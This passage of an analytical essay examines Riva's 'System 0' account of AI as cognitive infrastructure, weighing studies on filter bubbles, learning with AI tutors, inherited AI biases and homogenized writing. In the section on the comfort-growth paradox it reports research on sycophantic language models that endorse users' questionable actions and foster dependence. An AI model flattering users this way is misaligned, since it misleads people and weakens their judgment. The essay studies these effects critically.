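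Jara-Ettinger doubts that AI passes the removal test. He asks whether all the people who don't use ChatGPT are really that different from those who do. That is a good question about ChatGPT, but System 0 also includes search engines and feeds, which far fewer people live without. He adds that people have worried about critical thinking with every kind of progress, and that "it hasn't quite happened". Those false alarms are a reason to be calmer about AI, but they don't show that the current worry is wrong.

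Elizabeth Churchill, who heads the department of human-computer interaction at the Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, likes the idea of System 0. She compares it to hunger or pain, which can influence a decision before a person has thought about it. She imagines someone with a broken toe wearing a boot that contains an AI agent. Without it, they might walk on the side of the foot to avoid pain and heal badly, so the boot nudges them toward a better way of walking. The boot is a much better example than ChatGPT of AI acting before a person thinks, because the wearer doesn't ask it anything.

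Churchill would also like System 0 to list its sources and warn users that there may be others it missed. This would at least address omissions, though the warning wouldn't tell users what was missing.

### Whether citizens still share the same facts

In the cognitive infrastructure paper, Riva extends the worry about missing information from one diner to a whole society. He starts from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, which holds that people evolved reasoning mainly to persuade others and judge their arguments. On this theory, people reason poorly alone and better in groups, where they criticize each other. Riva adds that groups can do this well only if their members start from the same basic facts. He claims that AI now selects different facts for different people to hold their attention, which deprives citizens of common ground.

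This can happen even when everything people read is true. In a town arguing about a new bypass, one resident's feed might be full of accurate reports about asthma near busy roads, while another's is full of accurate reports about shops that lost customers when a bypass opened. Each could still conclude that the other is ignorant or dishonest. Riva blurs this point when he writes of "different versions of reality", which sounds as if someone must be wrong.

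Riva's invented story of the mayor's online forum combines two separate problems. The software rewards angry posts, and the residents split into small groups with narrow interests. Software that showed everyone the same angry posts would also damage the debate, but people would still share the same facts.

Newspapers, libraries and search engines have always filtered what people know. Riva replies to this objection that the individual features of AI filtering may be old, but their combination and scale are new. AI systems filter all the time, learn from each user and share data across search, news, shopping and social life. Ganapini and colleagues add that older media used visible channels that many people shared, and did not adjust to each reader. They are right that two readers of the same newspaper can argue about the same front page, but readers have long picked newspapers that suit their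 politics, so the common ground was never complete. Search engines are an awkward case for Riva because they appear in the objection as an older filter, while he lists them as cognitive infrastructure.

The evidence is mixed on whether personalization leads people to know different things. When Riva mentions warnings about filter bubbles, he cites *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), by Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao, who studied the browsing histories of 50,000 people in the United States. They found that social media and search were associated with greater political distance between readers, but also with more exposure to the side a reader liked less.

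*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, bears more directly on Riva's claim. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' personalized feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. They found no significant change in political knowledge or polarization. Three months may be too short to undo years of filtering, and people still saw posts mostly from sources they had chosen. But if personalized ranking were a main cause of polarization, removing it should have had some visible effect.

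Both studies are about feeds and links, and chatbots could have the opposite effect. Ganapini and colleagues cite research in which people who used generative AI for creative work produced results more like each other's. They attribute this to the systems' shared training data and goals. If millions of people ask the same few models their questions, they may well get the same facts, with the same gaps. System 0 is then supposed to explain both why people come to know different things and why their ideas become more alike, so it needs to predict when each will happen. Researchers could start by having people with opposing politics ask their own chatbots the same question, then comparing the facts they get.

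## Dependence on AI and its effects on identity

A chatbot that supplies facts spares people the work of finding them, but Riva thinks people need some of that work to develop. This worry underlies his comfort-growth paradox.

### The comfort-growth paradox

Riva draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. But AI companies mostly want people to keep using their products, and according to Ganapini and colleagues, this leads them to make AI comfortable and predictable. People may then get more done and feel more capable while their abilities develop less.

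The paradox combines ease and agreeableness, which can occur separately. A student loses practice when a chatbot writes their essay, even if the chatbot is rude. If the student writes a bad essay and the chatbot praises it, they still get the practice but lose a reason to improve the essay.

The evidence on using AI to make tasks easier is mixed. *When AI performs, what remains?*, with Riva as first author, reviews several experiments with generative AI. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students practicing mathematics. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but on a later exam without it, these students scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with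 67% for those without it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite with undergraduates. Using ordinary generative AI to study a new topic raised their unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and they still had an advantage a week later. That advantage was larger for students who asked the AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them, although the students chose these strategies themselves. A student who reads a good explanation still has to understand it, so the paradox is most convincing when AI does what the person is trying to learn.

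In "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence," published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the actions were questionable. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes the results as showing that flattering replies can make people less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. Cheng and colleagues measured immediate reactions, so their results show why someone might come to depend on a flattering chatbot, but not what happens after a year of using one. In an experiment on economic decisions, however, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants considered a chatbot less useful when it was made more flattering.

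### Support that fades

Riva's remedy is "enhanced cognitive scaffolding", in which AI acts as a mentor. *The Architecture of Cognitive Amplification* describes its three parts: gradually reducing support as the learner improves, tailoring it to the individual, and keeping mental effort at a useful level.

Suppose a student has to find the original price of a jacket that costs $60 after a 20% discount. The tempting answer is $72, from adding 20% of $60. But the discount was 20% of the original price, $p$, so

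$$0.8p = 60,$$

which gives $p = 75$. An ordinary chatbot would supply the answer and the working, and the student could copy both. A scaffolding tutor would start by asking, "20% of what?" If the student understood that but got the division wrong, the tutor would help only with the division. It would use easy numbers at first, so that the arithmetic didn't distract from the idea.

After a few correct answers, the tutor would stop giving hints and only mark the results. The student would then work alone on a problem that looks different, such as finding the original population of a village that grew by 25% and now has 500 people. A student who understands the method writes $1.25p = 500$ and gets 400, while one who has only memorized "divide by 0.8" gets 625.

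*The Architecture of Cognitive Amplification* claims that existing research supports this approach, and there is good evidence for parts of it. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the drop in exam performance. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that 194 physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. But neither study isolates the effect of gradually withdrawing support, which separates Riva's remedy from a tutor that only gives good hints.

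*When AI performs, what remains?* lists fading support among the ideas still to be tested. Riva and his co-authors also want to know whether students with such support learn at least as much as students with no AI. A direct test would give two groups the same kind of hints, gradually withdraw them from only one, and examine both without help some weeks later.

In a related proposal, Riva and Pedreschi suggest that AI should switch between a "predictability mode", which builds trust, and a "growth mode", which adds challenges. This proposal is even further from being tested, because they describe their framework as "non-operational", so developers could not yet build from it. In their digital health paper *The Comfort-Growth Paradox of Technology* (2025), De Gaspari, Longoni and colleagues, including Riva, also recommend gradually reducing support. They stress that comfort has its own value,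 because patients need to feel safe before they will take on anything difficult.

Companies may have little reason to adopt the remedy. In an experiment with 199 US adults, Buçinca and colleagues found that deliberate obstacles made people rely less on bad AI recommendations but also like the system less. Sometimes users are right to want the easy version, as when a tourist just wants to read a menu.

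### When a company's goals feel like one's own

Sarah, the fictional office worker in Riva's cognitive infrastructure paper, worries about her identity as well as her skills. Software selects what she reads and watches and keeps showing her more of what she already likes, until it affects who she thinks she is. Cognitive colonization is the most developed version of this worry.

Ganapini and colleagues set four conditions for colonization: outsiders set the AI's direction, the person absorbs the results into their own judgment, the influence is hidden, and the person would reject it on reflection. One of their examples, which they call speculative, is a fitness watch that tells people how stressed they are. Suppose a company sets its watch to report stress often, because worried customers check it more. After some months, a wearer begins to feel stressed in the situations the watch used to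 flag, even on days when she leaves it at home. This would be colonization if she didn't know about the company's settings and would object to them if she did.

The same watch can also help distinguish colonization from offloading, deference and manipulation. When the wearer lets it count her steps, she offloads a task but keeps her own goal. When she feels fine but accepts its assessment that she needs rest, she is knowingly deferring to it. If the company times a notification to make her open the app, it is manipulating her, but she could notice and ignore the notification. Colonization is harder to resist because she experiences the stress as her own feeling.

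Advertising seems to meet the same conditions. A teenager who grows up with pictures of very thin models may come to dislike their own body without knowing why or wanting to. Ganapini and colleagues reply that people can in principle inspect the agendas in language and culture, whereas companies keep AI's goals secret. But teenagers rarely inspect the agendas in advertising, and a law could make AI companies disclose more. Secrecy may make AI's influence worse without making it a new kind of influence.

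Their evidence from writing is also mixed. Some people who used AI-suggested email replies found it hard to tell the suggested wording from their own, as you would expect if they had absorbed it. But Ganapini and colleagues also cite the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people present AI-written text as their own without feeling that it belongs to them, which looks more like the opposite of absorption.

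### Does a lasting bias make AI part of the mind?

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provides the best evidence that people absorb an AI's errors. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and used the more common cell color to judge whether a patient had an invented disease. Some also saw an AI's diagnosis, which was always wrong on one type of picture and correct on the rest.

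In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who saw the verdicts misjudged 35% of these pictures, compared with 6% for those who didn't. When the verdicts disappeared, the first group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the second group. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% once the verdicts were gone. Participants also tended to extend the AI's error to new pictures that had equal numbers of both colors and therefore no correct answer.

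Ganapini and colleagues say this finding directly tests for colonization, but it tests only one of the conditions. The "AI" was a set of labels that the researchers had prepared, not a generative system, and it had a fixed error rather than a goal. The problem was also not well hidden, since 58% of the assisted group in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third noticed that the AI made mistakes.

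Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a wrong rule from the labels. Neither explanation requires AI to be part of the mind, and a bias that persists after people stop using the AI is evidence against that idea. If Otto loses his notebook, he no longer knows where the museum is. If he still knew, we would say he had memorized the address. Similarly, a bias that remains without the AI must be in the person's brain. Ganapini and colleagues count whatever the brain carries out as "native" to the mind, so by their definition the learned bias is native and the AI is only its source.

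Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a general message about possible AI errors and biases made people less likely to acquire the AI's bias. Participants assisted by AI still made more errors than those working without it.

Ganapini and colleagues also rely on *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), which reports a set of experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, people glimpsed sets of twelve faces and said whether each set looked sad or happy overall. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer to each set before seeing the classifier's. Their rate of "sad" answers rose from 50% before they saw any of the classifier's answers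 to 61% in the last round. The rate did not clearly rise when participants saw other people's answers instead.

Ganapini and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of integration, but a simpler explanation is that the classifier was more biased than the people, so participants had more bias to learn. Beliefs about AI mattered too. In another version, participants saw other people's answers but thought they came from AI. Their rate of "sad" answers still rose from 49% to about 55%, although there was no AI that could have become part of their minds.

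Only one of the main experiments used generative AI. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. Most of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% after, while a group that saw abstract patterns showed no clear change. Glickman and Sharot say it is unknown whether such effects last. They also found that an accurate algorithm made people's own judgments more accurate, which suggests that people learn from both accurate and inaccurate AI.

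Ganapini and colleagues cite as similar evidence a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) that used generative AI. The study followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. People who wrote with a language model were worse at quoting their essays immediately afterwards, and their brain activity was less coordinated across regions while they wrote. Only 18 people returned for a session in which they switched conditions. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, caution that these findings don't establish lasting decline or damage to the brain. People can also be expected to remember less of an essay when a machine wrote some of it.

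### Taking the AI away

Riva proposes measuring dependence more directly, using what he calls "infrastructure breakdown" methods. Participants would work in an apparently neutral digital setting while AI filtered, ranked and summarized information in the background. Once they were used to the AI, researchers would remove or degrade it and record changes in performance, attention and strategy. He also suggests studying natural breakdowns, such as a platform changing how it ranks news.

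Studies in *When AI performs, what remains?* already come close to this, although they mostly involve AI that people knowingly use. In experiments with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for short arithmetic and reading tasks, then took it away after about ten minutes. Those people went on to solve fewer problems and give up more often than people who had never had the assistant, especially if they had asked it for answers rather than hints. Ten minutes is too short for the habitual use that Riva's account of the extended mind requires, so the drop in performance doesn't prove deep integration. It may partly reflect that people lose motivation when help disappears.

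Longer studies have had mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that they kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was down, apparently because they had learned from it. But Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That AI wasn't generative, and the study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

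Riva hopes that breakdown tests will distinguish ordinary tool use from deep integration, but for that, researchers need to predict the result. Ganapini and colleagues count it as evidence of integration when drivers get lost without satellite navigation and when people keep an AI's bias after losing access to it. These findings are compatible, since someone could lose a skill and keep a bias. But if both loss and persistence count as evidence, almost any result will seem to confirm the theory. A better experiment would also take a human helper away from a comparison group and keep testing everyone for several weeks. If both groups' performance dropped equally and soon recovered, there would be little reason to think that AI had become part of anyone's mind.

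### The Digital We

Riva extends the worry about identity to groups in his article on the digital "we". He argues that people evolved to think in a "we mode", in which they form shared intentions and act together. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs share a goal, but each also watches where the other is looking, matches the other's pace and notices when the other is struggling. Riva traces shared intention to bodily processes such as joint attention, synchronized movement, emotional attunement and coordinated brain activity between people.

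Social media and AI change the conditions under which a "we" forms. Riva argues that communication through algorithms removes many bodily cues and brings similar people together, while generative AI makes what people create less varied. He connects both to the comfort-growth paradox, since groups also need disagreement and surprise to develop. For example, people who share every opinion may enjoy their group chat, but they never have to explain themselves there to someone who sees things differently.

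The bodily part of the argument is plausible for moving a sofa, but less plausible as an account of everything groups do. Programmers who have never met clearly share intentions when they build software together, so bodily presence can't be necessary. It may still make a shared intention easier to form or help it survive a disagreement. A useful test would be to have groups plan something in person, by video and by text, and compare which plans survive a disagreement. Riva calls for technology that extends contact between people rather than replacing it, and that encourages discovery.

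### How views can drift apart while work becomes more alike

Riva expects personalized AI to give people different facts, but he also expects generative AI to make their work more similar. The best-known evidence for this similarity comes from Doshi and Hauser (2024), who studied 293 people writing short stories, some of whom could get story ideas from GPT-4. The 600 judges rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more like each other.

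Both effects are possible, depending on how much the AI adapts to each user. Suppose that Ana rates a plan for a new park 8 out of 10 and Ben rates it 2, a gap of 6 points. They ask the same chatbot for a rating, and each moves halfway toward its answer. If it gives both a 5, they end at 6.5 and 3.5, and the gap shrinks to 3. If it repeats each person's own rating, the gap stays at 6. If it gives each a more extreme version of their own rating, 9 for Ana and 1 for Ben, they end at 8.5 and 1.5, and the gap grows to 7.

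Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment fits this pattern. They gave 1,500 people 30 economic decisions and a chatbot to discuss them with. The chatbot was somewhat flattering, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Making it more flattering weakened this effect. Riva's fear of fragmentation is therefore most plausible for systems that adapt strongly to each user, while his fear of sameness is most plausible for systems that give everyone much the same answer.

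The two can also happen together, because chatbots can give people different facts in the same style. Ana's chatbot could tell her about the park's benefits and Ben's could tell him about its cost, in paragraphs that sound as if one person wrote them. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar stories were, which is little evidence of whether people agree on facts.

Later research suggests that how similar AI-assisted writing becomes depends partly on the writers' goals. Jo and Raghavan found that writers rewarded for originality copied fewer AI suggestions word for word and produced more varied texts, though still less varied than texts written without AI. A similar loss of variety may be occurring across science. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who adopted AI tools published more and received more citations, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered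 a narrower range of topics. Most of the decades they studied came before chatbots, so the narrowing can't be mainly due to ChatGPT. Scientists may have moved toward subjects with plenty of data, where AI tools work best.
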